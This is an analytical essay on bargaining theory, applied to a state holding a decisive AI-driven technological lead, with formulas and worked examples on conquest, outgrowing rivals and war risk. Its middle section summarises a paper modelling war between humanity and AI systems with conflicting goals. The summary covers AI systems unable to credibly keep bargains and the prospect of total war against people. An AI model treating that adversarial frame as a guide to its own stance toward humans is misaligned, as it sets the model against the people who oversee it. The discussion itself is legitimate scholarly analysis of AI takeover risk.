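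Other definitions have different requirements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the actor can get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (pimpale) requires that the actor can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology and plausibly has the political will to do it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction. This distinction matters for bargaining because a state that can only destroy its rivals would rather not carry out its threat, while a state that can rule them may gain by doing so.

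Here, a decisive advantage means a technological lead large enough for its holder to impose its own terms, by force or by outgrowing the rest. The leader, who holds this advantage, and the follower are bargaining over everything they could have in future if they settled peacefully, including land, income and resources in space.

### What the leader could do without a deal

The leader could conquer the follower, seize resources that nobody owns yet, or grow until the follower no longer matters. Forethought leaves conquest aside and examines the other two.

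A country could outgrow the rest of the world if AI could do both mental and physical work. It could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. A large economy would pull further ahead of a small one, until it produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Space is another route, because only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to take control of the solar system could make the lead permanent.

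To help classify these possibilities, we can ask whether the action would end the bargaining, whether the leader gains while the talks continue, and whether conflict could start without anyone choosing it.

| | Ends the bargaining? | Leader gains during the talks? | Could start without anyone choosing it? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off conquest | Yes | No | No | Outside option |
| Seizing unclaimed resources all at once | Largely | No | No | Outside option |
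| Seizing them bit by bit | No | Yes | No, but a clash over a claim could | Deadlock payoff |
| Steady outgrowing | No | Yes | No | Deadlock payoff |
| Accidental or forced war | Yes | No | Yes | Breakdown payoff |

The lead affects what each side would have after a war like the one in the last row, even though such a war is not a way of using the lead. One technological advantage can therefore give its holder all three kinds of payoff, and their values may be very different.

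### Would the lead be decisive?

A leader that wanted to conquer a nuclear power would have to prevent retaliation or make it harmless. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists ways to do this, including a first strike that destroys all the follower's weapons or cuts off its commanders, and defences that stop whatever the follower launches.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani regard nuclear deterrence as a key check on technologically stronger states. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview with 80,000 Hours, if just 5 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons survived a very successful first strike, they could still do vast damage to the United States. Few leaders would take that gamble, and AI could not give them certainty.

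Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view. The version in AI Frontiers accepts that the attacker has the harder task, since it must destroy every weapon and prevent a launch on warning. But it argues that a state with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures fast enough to keep its deterrent credible.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon doubts that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would find hard to overcome. Others think spies would soon erode any lead. Rendall and colleagues consider the effects of superintelligence very hard to predict, and suggest that people may be no better at foreseeing them than gorillas would be at foreseeing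 how humans might defeat gorillas.

A stronger state may fail to get its way even against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. An AI lead might likewise improve a state's chances in a war, or its position in negotiations, without letting it dictate terms with losses it would accept.

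Nobody has settled this question, and the answer affects how much a technological lead is worth in bargaining. If conquest is an outside option, a lead that falls somewhat short of decisive may not raise the leader's share at all, because conquest is then worth less than the share the leader would get anyway. If conquest is part of the disagreement point, a weaker lead still raises the leader's share, but by less.

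### Conquest as an outside option

The argument for treating conquest as an outside option needs four premises: conquest ends the bargaining, it brings the leader nothing until it happens, the follower can anticipate it and make a better offer, and the leader would prefer it to a bad deal. If all four are true, the outside option principle applies to conquest.

Conquest ends the bargaining if it leaves the follower with nothing to withhold. But a defeated population can refuse to work or can fight an occupation for years, and the conqueror may eventually have to negotiate with it. Then the war is a costly stage of the bargaining, as in Wagner's model, and the leader's payoff from fighting depends partly on the deal that would end the war. Advanced AI could reduce the need to negotiate, because a leader whose machines did all the work would not need the follower's labour and might be able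 to police a conquered country with few soldiers.

The leader may not have to wait for its gains. It could take one province or one shipping lane, resume talks, and benefit from what it had taken while they continued. Conquest in small steps is therefore closer to a deadlock payoff than to an outside option. It is plausible against a follower that would not risk nuclear war over one province, but each step also gives the follower time to prepare.

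The premise about a better offer can fail when the advantage is secret. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. Nuclear weapons are public, but a secret swarm of drones is covert, so its owner cannot show it to the follower to get a better offer. The follower may then offer too little, and the leader may attack even though both would have preferred a deal. Pimpale similarly says that covert capabilities tend to do more harm because their owners have to use them to benefit from them.

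The Foundation for American Innovation's essay describes a disarming first strike that could begin and end a war within hours. If the leader could launch such a strike as soon as the follower refused its final offer, the follower would have no time to make a better counteroffer. This is Shaked's variant of the game, in which a party with a good enough outside option may get much more than the option is worth.

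Finally, the leader may not want to conquer anyone. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to take over the world, and pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's horror at the number of bodies a preventive war would leave. A leader with such scruples has a worse outside option than its weapons alone would give it. It could still threaten an attack it would rather not make, but to be believed it would need to commit itself to carrying out the threat. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states bind themselves, which would make both coercion and cooperation easier.

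The argument is therefore strongest when the leader has a public capability, expects to win quickly and with small losses, and is not very reluctant to use force. The argument also requires the leader to give the follower time to respond, which a leader relying on surprise would not want to do.

### Outgrowing as a deadlock payoff

A leader that is outgrowing the follower collects its growing income every year that the talks continue, just as the workers in the earlier strike example collected their casual earnings. The leader does not have to leave the talks to receive this income, so even a small amount counts towards its share.

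This assumes that the leader would keep pulling ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI lasts. The model follows the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Wider use provides experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Copying and other forces tend to close the gaps.

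When hardware is plentiful, this loop can widen the gaps in quality and use even if each would shrink on its own. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, each link in the loop has a strength of 0.9, and each gap would close on its own at a rate of 0.2 a year. The lead grows because the product of the two link strengths, 0.81, is larger than the product of the two closing rates, 0.04.

Sytsma also ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The model tended towards parity in 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap was still widening, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

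These percentages depend partly on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. A lead in AI directly speeds up its own growth in 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases, and the chosen range makes that effect positive in five out of eight draws. The study is better evidence that a lasting lead is possible than that it is likely.

Forethought is more cautious about a single country. Other countries can trade with each other, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter now. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States would then have to stop others from copying its technology, which would take a large, well-coordinated effort because its own companies would want to sell abroad.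 In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader replies that secrets would leak less once AI systems did the research and few humans knew the details. The reader also thinks that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone if the others did not attack it or cut off its trade.

Trade also makes the deadlock payoff harder to calculate. If the bargaining covers trade, the leader's income during deadlock is what it would earn without trade. Forethought suggests that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If trade continues during the talks, both sides can do well without a settlement and may have little to gain from one.

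The follower may be growing too. Under the split-the-difference rule, the leader's share rises with the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, but a follower that becomes ten times richer in absolute terms may not mind waiting. The leader's faster growth puts pressure on the follower mainly when both want the same limited things, such as territory or the sun's energy, or when the follower fears what the leader will later do with its wealth.

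The leader also cannot keep outgrowing the follower indefinitely. Once the leader owns nearly everything, the follower has little left to bargain with, and the talks are effectively over even if neither side has left. Calling the leader's income a deadlock payoff fits the years before that point, but it fits less well if the process takes only a few months.

### War as a breakdown payoff

Suppose the leader neither wants to attack nor cares about growing faster. Its lead could still affect the deal if the talks might end in a war that neither side chose and the leader would do better in that war. The follower would then have more to fear from each refusal.

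Rendall and colleagues describe several ways such a war could start. Automated weapons leave less time to decide in a crisis. A state that is losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, and a secret cyberattack could disable a government's forces without its knowledge, so both sides might expect to win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

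Many of these wars would result from someone's decision, which is a reason to doubt that they count as breakdowns. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) considers a follower that can wait or attack the leader's AI programme. The follower has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but a strong one if a sudden advance would leave it at the leader's mercy. A follower that attacks for this reason is using an outside option of its own, and a leader that understood the danger could offer it better terms.

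A useful test is whether a better offer would prevent the war. No offer can stop a faulty sensor from triggering a launch, or a third country from starting a war that draws in both sides, so these events are breakdowns in the model's sense. If the follower attacks out of fear, that is a breakdown for the leader only to the extent that the leader cannot foresee the attack or cannot make a promise the follower would believe. Patell and Guest stress that this fear could lead to war even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible.

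The leader also probably would not do well in an unplanned war. If it chose when to attack, it could prepare, hide its intentions and strike first, but an accidental war may start before its weapons are ready or while the follower's forces are on alert. The leader's breakdown payoff is therefore probably lower than its payoff from conquest. If the war destroyed most of what both sides wanted, both breakdown payoffs would be close to zero, and the leader would benefit little from the risk of breakdown.

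The remaining premise is that a settlement would remove the danger. If the risk of war is the same with or without a deal, the breakdown payoffs do not affect the terms. Let λ be the yearly risk of war, ρ both sides' discount rate, and b₁ and b₂ their breakdown payoffs. Suppose neither side gets anything during deadlock, and that a deal gives party 1 a share x until war comes. The deal is then worth (ρx + λb₁)/(ρ + λ) to party 1, while disagreement is worth λb₁/(ρ + λ). Party 1's gain from the deal is ρx/(ρ + λ), and party 2's is ρ(1 − x)/(ρ + λ). The two gains are equal when x is one half, whatever b₁ and b₂ are. A treaty that divides up space but leaves both arsenals on alert comes close to this case.

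### Patience and the risk of war

If a settlement would end the risk of war, each party's disagreement payoff is a weighted average of its deadlock and breakdown payoffs. The weight on the breakdown payoff is λ/(λ + ρ), from the formula derived earlier, and the table gives its values.

| Discount rate (ρ) | Risk of war 0.1% a year | Risk of war 1% a year | Risk of war 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
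| 5% a year | 2% | 17% | 50% |
| 1% a year | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1% a year | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.01% a year | 91% | 99% | 99.8% |

A government that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year can almost ignore a one-in-a-thousand annual risk of war. If a party discounts at only 0.01 per cent, the same risk makes its disagreement payoff almost equal to its breakdown payoff, because it loses almost nothing by waiting a year and war is the main danger in refusing an offer.

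Parties bargaining over the long-term future might be this patient, since distant resources will mostly still be there after a few years of talks, but actual governments may be less so. A president who has a 10 per cent chance of losing office each year, and does not care what happens afterwards, in effect discounts at about 10 per cent a year. A war risk of 1 per cent a year then gives the breakdown payoff a weight of only 9 per cent. By this formula, the breakdown description fits better for rulers who expect to stay in power and care about the distant future, and the deadlock description fits better for most others.

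The table also assumes that deadlock would last until war came. If the leader could outgrow the follower in ten years and would be safe from attack after that, a war risk of 1 per cent a year would give about a 10 per cent chance of war before then. For perfectly patient parties, the disagreement payoff would then be a weighted average, with about nine-tenths of the weight on the result of outgrowing and one-tenth on the result of war. A small risk of war dominates only when nothing else is likely to end the deadlock first, and a rapidly growing leader might end it by outgrowing the follower.

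If conquest is an outside option, it changes the deal only when it is worth more to the leader than the share the two sides' disagreement payoffs would give the leader.

### How writers on AI describe the bargaining

Most of this literature is about whether a lead would be decisive or would cause a war, and much less of it is about the terms of a deal. The two blocs in Sytsma's study do not bargain, and Sytsma explicitly does not claim that an economic advantage amounts to coercive dominance. The study provides something like the leader's income during deadlock, but not the terms the leader could get because of it.

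Forethought comes closer to an answer when it says that a leader with more than half of world output would have a strong BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The leader could use it to get a trade deal that avoided the losses from cutting off trade and still let it outgrow the rest. But a BATNA can mean either what the leader gets during a deadlock, which is a disagreement payoff, or what it gets by leaving for good, which is an outside option. If the leader could stop trading for a while and resume later, it could expect the value of not trading plus part of what the deal saves. If it had to stop for good, the follower could offer it only the value of stopping and keep all the savings.

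In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model of war as a costly lottery to humanity and AI systems with roughly human abilities and conflicting goals. Goldstein argues that the two sides might fight because the AI systems' abilities are hard to measure and because an AI that is becoming more capable could not credibly promise to keep to today's bargain.

The parties in this model either fight or make a deal, which makes war look like an exit. Goldstein does not say where in the bargaining range the deal would fall, so the choice between an outside option and a disagreement point never comes up, though it would affect the terms. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, and the AI systems had a 70 per cent chance of winning and held nothing at the start. They would get 56 per cent of the resources if war were an outside option and 66 per cent if it were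 the disagreement point.

A total war would come much closer to ending the bargaining than a limited one, which leaves room for talks. States often limit their wars by stopping at obvious lines, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein argues that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so they would share few such lines with people. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war, but a side that expects the other to wage total war does best to do the same.

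Goldstein sets aside AI systems that are vastly stronger than humanity, on the grounds that the stronger side loses almost nothing in a conflict, as when people step on anthills. In that case, it hardly matters whether conquest is an outside option or the disagreement point. If the leader is certain to win without losses, conquest is worth the whole total to it, so it gets everything either way. The distinction matters when the leader would probably win but would suffer losses it would rather avoid.

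## The shares each description predicts

When the leader would lose something in a conflict, its share depends on how its advantage affects the bargaining. A simple case shows how much the share can differ.

Suppose the leader and the follower are bargaining over resources worth 1, such as the energy and materials of the solar system beyond the Earth. These resources are unclaimed, so existing holdings do not affect the shares. The two parties are equally patient, exchange offers rapidly, and value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. In a conflict, the leader takes everything with probability p, which is at least one half, and otherwise the follower does. Conflict reduces the leader's payoff by c₁ and the follower's by c₂, whoever wins. The shares that follow are calculations from these assumptions, not published forecasts.

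### Two formulas

Conflict is worth p − c₁ to the leader and 1 − p − c₂ to the follower. These add up to 1 − c₁ − c₂, so an agreement creates a surplus of c₁ + c₂.

If the conflict payoffs are the disagreement payoffs, the leader gets its own payoff plus half the surplus:

p − c₁ + (c₁ + c₂)/2 = p + (c₂ − c₁)/2.

If conflict is an outside option, we start from the deal the two would make if neither could fight. That deal is an equal split. The leader would rather fight than accept half only if p − c₁ is more than one half, and then the follower offers it exactly p − c₁. The leader therefore gets

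the larger of ½ and p − c₁.

The follower could start a conflict too, but that would be worth less than half to it, so its option never binds.

| Leader's chance of winning | Cost to leader | Cost to follower | Leader's share if conflict is a disagreement payoff | Leader's share if conflict is an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
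| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

When both sides have the same cost of conflict c, the disagreement formula reduces to p. The gap between the two predicted shares is then the smaller of p − ½, which applies when the option does not bind, and c, which applies when it does. For c = 0.15, the gap grows from zero at p = 0.5 to 0.15 at p = 0.65 and stays there for higher p. Because the gap never exceeds c, it approaches zero as c does.

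A small gap can still matter a great deal to the follower. In the third row, the follower's share is 0.03 in one model and two-thirds larger, at 0.05, in the other. If the total is the sun's energy, the difference of 0.02 is tens of millions of times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

With unequal costs, the leader's shares under the two models differ by (c₁ + c₂)/2 whenever the option binds. This is half the width of Fearon's bargaining range, because the leader gets the bottom of the range in the outside-option model and the middle under the disagreement formula. Even a leader with no cost of fighting would therefore get more under the disagreement formula, as long as the follower's cost is positive.

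### What the follower stands to lose

In the last row of the table, the follower has a one-in-five chance of winning a conflict and would lose 0.5 by fighting, so conflict is worth −0.3 to it and 0.7 to the leader. An agreement saves 0.6. If conflict is the disagreement point, each side gains half of that, or 0.3, so the leader gets everything and the follower gets nothing. The follower accepts because 0 is better than −0.3. If its loss from fighting were larger, the formula would give the leader more than 1, and the follower would have to make up the difference from what it already owned.

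If conflict is an outside option, the leader gets 0.70 whether the follower's loss from an attack, c₂, is 0.1 or 0.5. The leader decides whether to attack, and it compares only its own payoffs. An attack gives it 0.7 in either case, so an offer of 0.7 is enough to prevent one, even when the follower would lose 0.5.

The follower cannot protect itself in this way when each refusal carries some risk of a conflict that nobody chose. If it refuses an offer, it risks its own losses from that conflict, and the larger those losses are, the worse the terms it will accept.

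The topsoil case from Wickelgren shows the same contrast. If the work cost the mining company $100,000 instead of $30,000, the split-the-difference rule would raise its payment to the farmer from $19,000 to $54,000. Under the outside option principle, the payment would stay at $8,000, because the higher cost doesn't change what the work is worth to the farmer.

The disagreement formula can also give the leader less than half when it has a lot to lose from conflict. Suppose p is 0.6, and conflict would cost the leader 0.3 and the follower nothing, perhaps because only the leader has vulnerable cities. The leader then gets 0.45 if conflict is the disagreement point, but 0.5 if conflict is an outside option that it never uses.

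The follower's losses matter under the outside option principle too if the follower does not know the leader's cost. Suppose p is 0.8 and the follower thinks the leader's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3, so conflict is worth between 0.5 and 0.8 to the leader. Suppose the follower also in effect makes one final offer, as the satisfied party does in Powell's game. A lower offer lets the follower keep more if the leader accepts, but it makes an attack more likely. The follower's best offer is 0.70 if conflict would cost it 0.1, and 0.75 if conflict would cost it 0.2. If conflict would cost it 0.3 or more, it offers 0.80, which rules out an attack. A follower facing ruin may therefore offer more than it would if it knew the leader's cost, but never more than 0.80, the most that any leader could get by fighting.

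A leader that could commit itself to attack unless the follower met a particular demand would do better than either formula implies. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) studies irrevocable challenges of this sort, such as sending troops across a border with orders not to turn back. The best challenge demands the most that the other side would concede to avoid a fight. In this example that is p + c₂, or 0.75 in the first row of the table, where the two formulas give 0.60 and 0.50. Baliga and Sjöström also find that a higher cost of conflict can make conflict more likely, since each side expects the other to give way and both may issue challenges.

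### What each model rewards

The formulas also show what a party gains by changing its military position. The table shows how much each of three small changes alters the leader's share, as long as the option does not start or stop binding.

| Change | Disagreement payoff | Outside option, not binding | Outside option, binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning rises by 0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
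| Leader's cost of conflict falls by 0.01 | +0.005 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Follower's cost of conflict rises by 0.01 | +0.005 | 0 | 0 |

The follower would prepare differently in the two models. Shelters that cut its losses in a war improve its terms if conflict is the disagreement point, but not if conflict is an outside option. Weapons that could hurt the leader help in both models. They help twice as much when conflict is a binding outside option, because each unit of damage they could do then reduces the leader's share by one unit.

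If conflict is a disagreement payoff, even a slightly larger lead raises the leader's share. If conflict is an outside option that costs the leader 0.15, a larger lead doesn't raise its share until p passes 0.65, after which the share rises by as much as p does. Suppose p is now 0.55 and the leader can raise it at a cost of 0.005 for every 0.01. Under the disagreement formula, every step gains twice what it costs. Under the outside option principle, the leader breaks even only when p reaches 0.75, so it should either raise p well beyond 0.75 or not start. The principle therefore discourages a race for a small advantage, but not a race that one side expects to win by a wide margin.

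Economists have found that the rule for dividing a prize affects how much the parties spend on arms. In *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006), two sides choose their arms spending before they bargain. A side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the total spent on arms. Its share of the prize under a peaceful settlement is a weighted average of that chance, with weight γ, and one half. Each side spends γ/4 of the prize on arms. If γ is zero, it spends nothing because arms have no effect on the settlement.

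Under the split-the-difference rule, γ equals the fraction of the prize that would survive a war. If a war would destroy 0.2 of the prize, each side spends 0.2 of the prize on arms and is left with 0.3. Together, the two sides spend twice as much on arms as the war would have destroyed.

Skaperdas does not consider the outside option principle, but it is easy to add to this example. If one side spends 0.2 on arms and the other spends 40 per cent less, the better-armed side would win a war with probability 0.625. Only 0.8 of the prize would survive, so war would be worth exactly half the prize to that side. This is no more than it would get from an equal split, so under the principle the side that spent less still gets half. The split-the-difference rule would give the side that spent less only 0.4.

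But total disarmament would not last under the principle. If neither side had arms, a side that bought a few would be certain to win a war, and the war would be worth 0.8 to it. Each side needs enough arms to keep the other's option from binding.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three other ways of dividing disputed land. When the two sides are alike, both spend less on guns and are better off under the rules that respond less to what each would get by fighting. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds trade and finds that, if the gains from trade are large enough, at least one of these rules can support peace without arms, whereas Nash's solution always leads to some arming.

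Nonviolent alternatives can cause similar waste. In *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining*, De Magistris (2021) considers a buyer who can spend money on finding another seller, although trading with the current one is efficient. The buyer spends more than is best for the two of them together, but only if the bargaining favours the seller. Investing in a technological lead differs somewhat from searching for another seller or stockpiling guns, because the research may also be useful in peacetime, and some of the spending would then be worthwhile regardless of its effect on the bargaining.

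### The same switch in the theory of the firm

Economists who study firms have found that this change of model can reverse a conclusion. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of who should own a firm's assets. People who work together often cannot write a contract about how hard each will work to improve the business, so they bargain over the proceeds afterwards. Owning an asset raises what a person could earn alone. If that amount is a disagreement payoff, ownership also raises the person's reward for making improvements. This suggests that the person with the important investment to make should own the assets.

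de Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, replaced the Nash solution in this theory with alternating offers. The original results hold if managers can do other work while they negotiate. If taking another job ends the negotiation, a manager with an important investment to make should sometimes not own the assets used in the work. Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, found that losing an asset can strengthen the loser's incentive to invest, and also traced the difference to how the theory treats threat points and outside options.

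A follow-up, *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999), works through an example from Hart and Moore in which a chef and a skipper offer cruises on a yacht. The skipper can raise their joint revenue from 80 to 100 by researching the route, which costs him 11. If the skipper owns the yacht and they separate, he can earn 60 with the research and 50 without it, and the chef can earn 20. If the chef owns it, she can earn 50 alone and he can earn 20, with or without the research.

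| Owner of the yacht | Skipper's gain from the research, split-the-difference rule | Skipper's gain from the research, outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 15 | 10 |
| Chef | 10 | 20 |

The research costs 11, so under the split-the-difference rule the skipper does it only if he owns the yacht, while under the outside option principle he does it only if the chef owns it. Under that principle, if he owns the yacht, he gets just what he could earn alone, which the research raises by 10. If the chef owns it, she gets 50 whether or not he does the research, and he keeps the rest, including the whole 20 that the research adds.

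The same thing happens between the leader and the follower. Suppose p is 0.8, both costs are 0.15, and the follower could add 0.10 to the total through work that is worthless without an agreement. If conflict is the disagreement point, the follower's share rises by half of what it added, from 0.20 to 0.25. If conflict is an outside option, the leader still gets 0.65, and the follower keeps the entire 0.10.

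This depends on the leader being unable to seize what the follower has added. *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* makes the corresponding point about the yacht. Suppose the skipper also modifies the keel, which raises his total cost to 16 and makes the yacht worth 10 more to whoever owns it after a separation. His gain is 20 if he owns the yacht but only 10 if the chef does, because his work now improves her outside option. Since the cost is 16, he invests only as the owner, as in the original theory.

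If the leader could likewise capture the follower's 0.10 in a conflict, its conflict payoff would rise by 0.08. The follower would then keep only 0.02 of what it had added, the same as if conflict were the disagreement point. The two models predict different incentives for the follower to create something new only to the extent that the leader cannot take the new thing by force.

### Diminishing returns and unequal patience

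So far every unit of resources has been worth the same, but a party with a whole galaxy might care little about a second one. Suppose each party's payoff is the square root of its share. Having everything is still worth 1, but having half is worth about 0.71, and we subtract the costs of conflict from these payoffs. Conflict becomes less attractive because it is a gamble between everything and nothing. Skaperdas shows that, with diminishing returns, both sides would rather take shares equal to their chances of winning than fight, even if fighting destroys nothing.

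The two sides may also differ in patience. If conflict is an outside option, the leader's share without it changes from one half to two-thirds if the leader's discount rate is half the follower's, and to one-third if it is twice the follower's. If the conflict payoffs are disagreement payoffs, which the parties in effect collect while they bargain, the leader gets its own disagreement payoff plus the same fraction of the surplus.

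The table shows recalculated shares for the four cases. Each cell lists the leader's share with conflict as a disagreement payoff, then its share with conflict as an outside option.

| Case | Original assumptions | Diminishing returns | Leader's discount rate half the follower's | Leader's discount rate twice the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.60, costs 0.15 each | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.55, 0.45 |
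| p = 0.80, costs 0.15 each | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.65 |
| p = 0.97, costs 0.02 each | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.96, 0.95 |
| p = 0.80, costs 0.10 and 0.50 | 1.00, 0.70 | 0.88, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.70 |

Diminishing returns make the choice of model more important in most of these cases. The leader now prefers a certain half to a conflict unless p − c₁ is above 0.71, so with p = 0.8 and c₁ = 0.15, conflict as an outside option no longer changes an equal split. If conflict is the disagreement payoff, the leader still gets a share of 0.77 with the same values.

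The gap between the two models' shares also no longer disappears when conflict has no costs. With a 0.8 chance of winning, the leader then gets 0.82 in one model and 0.64 in the other, because the risk of ending up with nothing is itself a reason not to fight. The two shares converge only if the leader is also nearly certain to win.

If only the follower has diminishing returns, it does worse in both models. Even if neither side could fight, it would get only a third of the total, like the risk-averse party in an earlier example. With p at 0.8 and costs of 0.15, conflict is worth 0.65 to the leader. As an outside option, conflict has no effect, because the leader would get two-thirds anyway. If conflict is the disagreement point, the leader gets 0.87.

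Patience can reverse which description gives the leader the larger share. A leader with a 0.6 chance of winning and half the follower's discount rate gets 0.67 if conflict is an outside option and 0.65 if it is the disagreement point. In the first case it gets two-thirds of the total because it is more patient, while in the second it gets its conflict payoff of 0.45 plus two-thirds of the 0.30 that an agreement saves. An impatient leader would get only a third of the total without its lead, so an outside option worth 0.45 is enough to be binding.

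The figures for disagreement payoffs depend on how a conflict would start. If it could start only by accident, and the risk of an accident were large compared with both discount rates, the parties would divide the surplus almost equally. The leader's share would then stay close to the first figure in the "original assumptions" column, however patient either side was.

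## A lead that is still growing, and deals made before it arrives

A technological lead usually takes years to build, and both sides can often foresee it. Suppose the leader and the follower are equals today, but in T years the leader will be able to impose terms that give it a share e of the total. The option to impose those terms can affect today's deal before the leader can use that option, as in Rubio's model of options whose value changes over time.

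### The share under a future option

The parties divide a total scaled to 1, have the same discount rate ρ and exchange offers rapidly. If e is more than one half, the option will be binding, so if the parties still have no deal in T years, the follower will then offer the leader exactly e and keep 1 − e.

Deadlock today leads to that later deal. One unit received in T years is worth exp(−ρT) now, so deadlock is worth e × exp(−ρT) to the leader and (1 − e) × exp(−ρT) to the follower. By settling now, the parties save the remainder, 1 − exp(−ρT), and they divide it equally because they are equally patient. The leader's share now is therefore

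½ + (e − ½) × exp(−ρT).

Suppose the option will be worth 0.9 in ten years, and both sides discount at 5 per cent a year. Deadlock is then worth 0.546 to the leader and 0.061 to the follower today. Settling now saves the remaining 0.393, and if the leader gets half of that, its total is about 0.74.

We can check this by working backwards with one offer a year, so that δ is 0.951:

- In year 10 the follower proposes, and it must offer the leader 0.900.
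- In year 9 the leader proposes. The follower could get 0.100 a year later, which is worth 0.095, so the leader keeps 0.905.
- In year 8 the follower proposes. The leader could get 0.905 a year later, so the follower offers 0.951 × 0.905 = 0.861.

Continuing in this way, the follower offers the leader 0.738 in year 0. If the leader makes the first offer instead, it gets 0.750. With daily offers, both figures are within 0.001 of 0.743. The gap between the leader's share and its share in Rubinstein's game shrinks by a factor of δ² every two rounds, and by a factor of exp(−ρT) over the whole period.

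The leader gets more than 0.546, the discounted value of the 0.9, because the follower also loses by waiting. Until the option arrives, it works like a disagreement payoff, so treating it as an outside option worth 0.546 today would understate the leader's share. The threshold still applies. An option that will be worth 0.4 in ten years does not affect a deal made now, because it will be too low to affect the deal even when it arrives.

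| Discount rate | Leader's share if the option (worth 0.9) is 2 years away | 10 years away | 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 5% a year | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 1% a year | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

For very patient parties, a lead that is decades away counts almost as much as one already in hand.

The date when the option arrives may also be uncertain. If it has the same chance λ of arriving each year, we replace exp(−ρT) with λ/(λ + ρ), the weight on the breakdown payoff in the earlier formula. With a 10 per cent chance each year, the leader's share in the example is 0.77.

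### Why a rising party cannot promise to keep today's terms

The formula assumes that today's deal is final. But if the parties are dividing territory, or an income that arrives every year, the leader could accept 0.74 now and demand 0.9 in ten years. The follower knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of war. Two parties divide an income each year, and either can fight to secure an expected share of all future income, though fighting destroys some of that income. They will fight if the amount one party could secure by fighting is about to rise by more than the surplus that peace preserves. A party that expects to grow stronger can offer the other all of this year's income and promise it a share in later years. But the other party won't believe a promise to accept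 less in later years than the stronger party could then get by fighting.

Suppose that a war would destroy a tenth of all future income and that each side would now win with probability 0.5. Fighting is worth 0.45 to each, so both would prefer an even split that lasted. But next year the leader's chance of winning will rise to 0.8, and fighting will be worth 0.72 to it. If the follower waits, it can get at most the whole income for one year and 0.28 a year after that. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is worth

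0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.28 = 0.316.

This is less than 0.45, so the follower attacks now. It would have waited if the leader's chance of winning were going to rise but stay below about 0.64.

The follower might also wait if the same rise took ten years. The leader could then give it most of the income in the early years, which at this discount factor would make up for the poor terms later. If the parties were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, even the entire income for ten years, followed by 0.28 a year, would be worth only 0.35 to the follower, so it would still rather fight. A slow shift in power is therefore as dangerous as a sudden one if the parties care mainly about the distant future.

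Powell shows that an advantage in striking first can cause war in the same way, because a state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to attack first. Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of the total and both sides are patient. If attacking first, instead of being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points, every peaceful division leaves at least one side better off attacking. A cyberweapon that could disable an opponent's forces might easily give that large an advantage.

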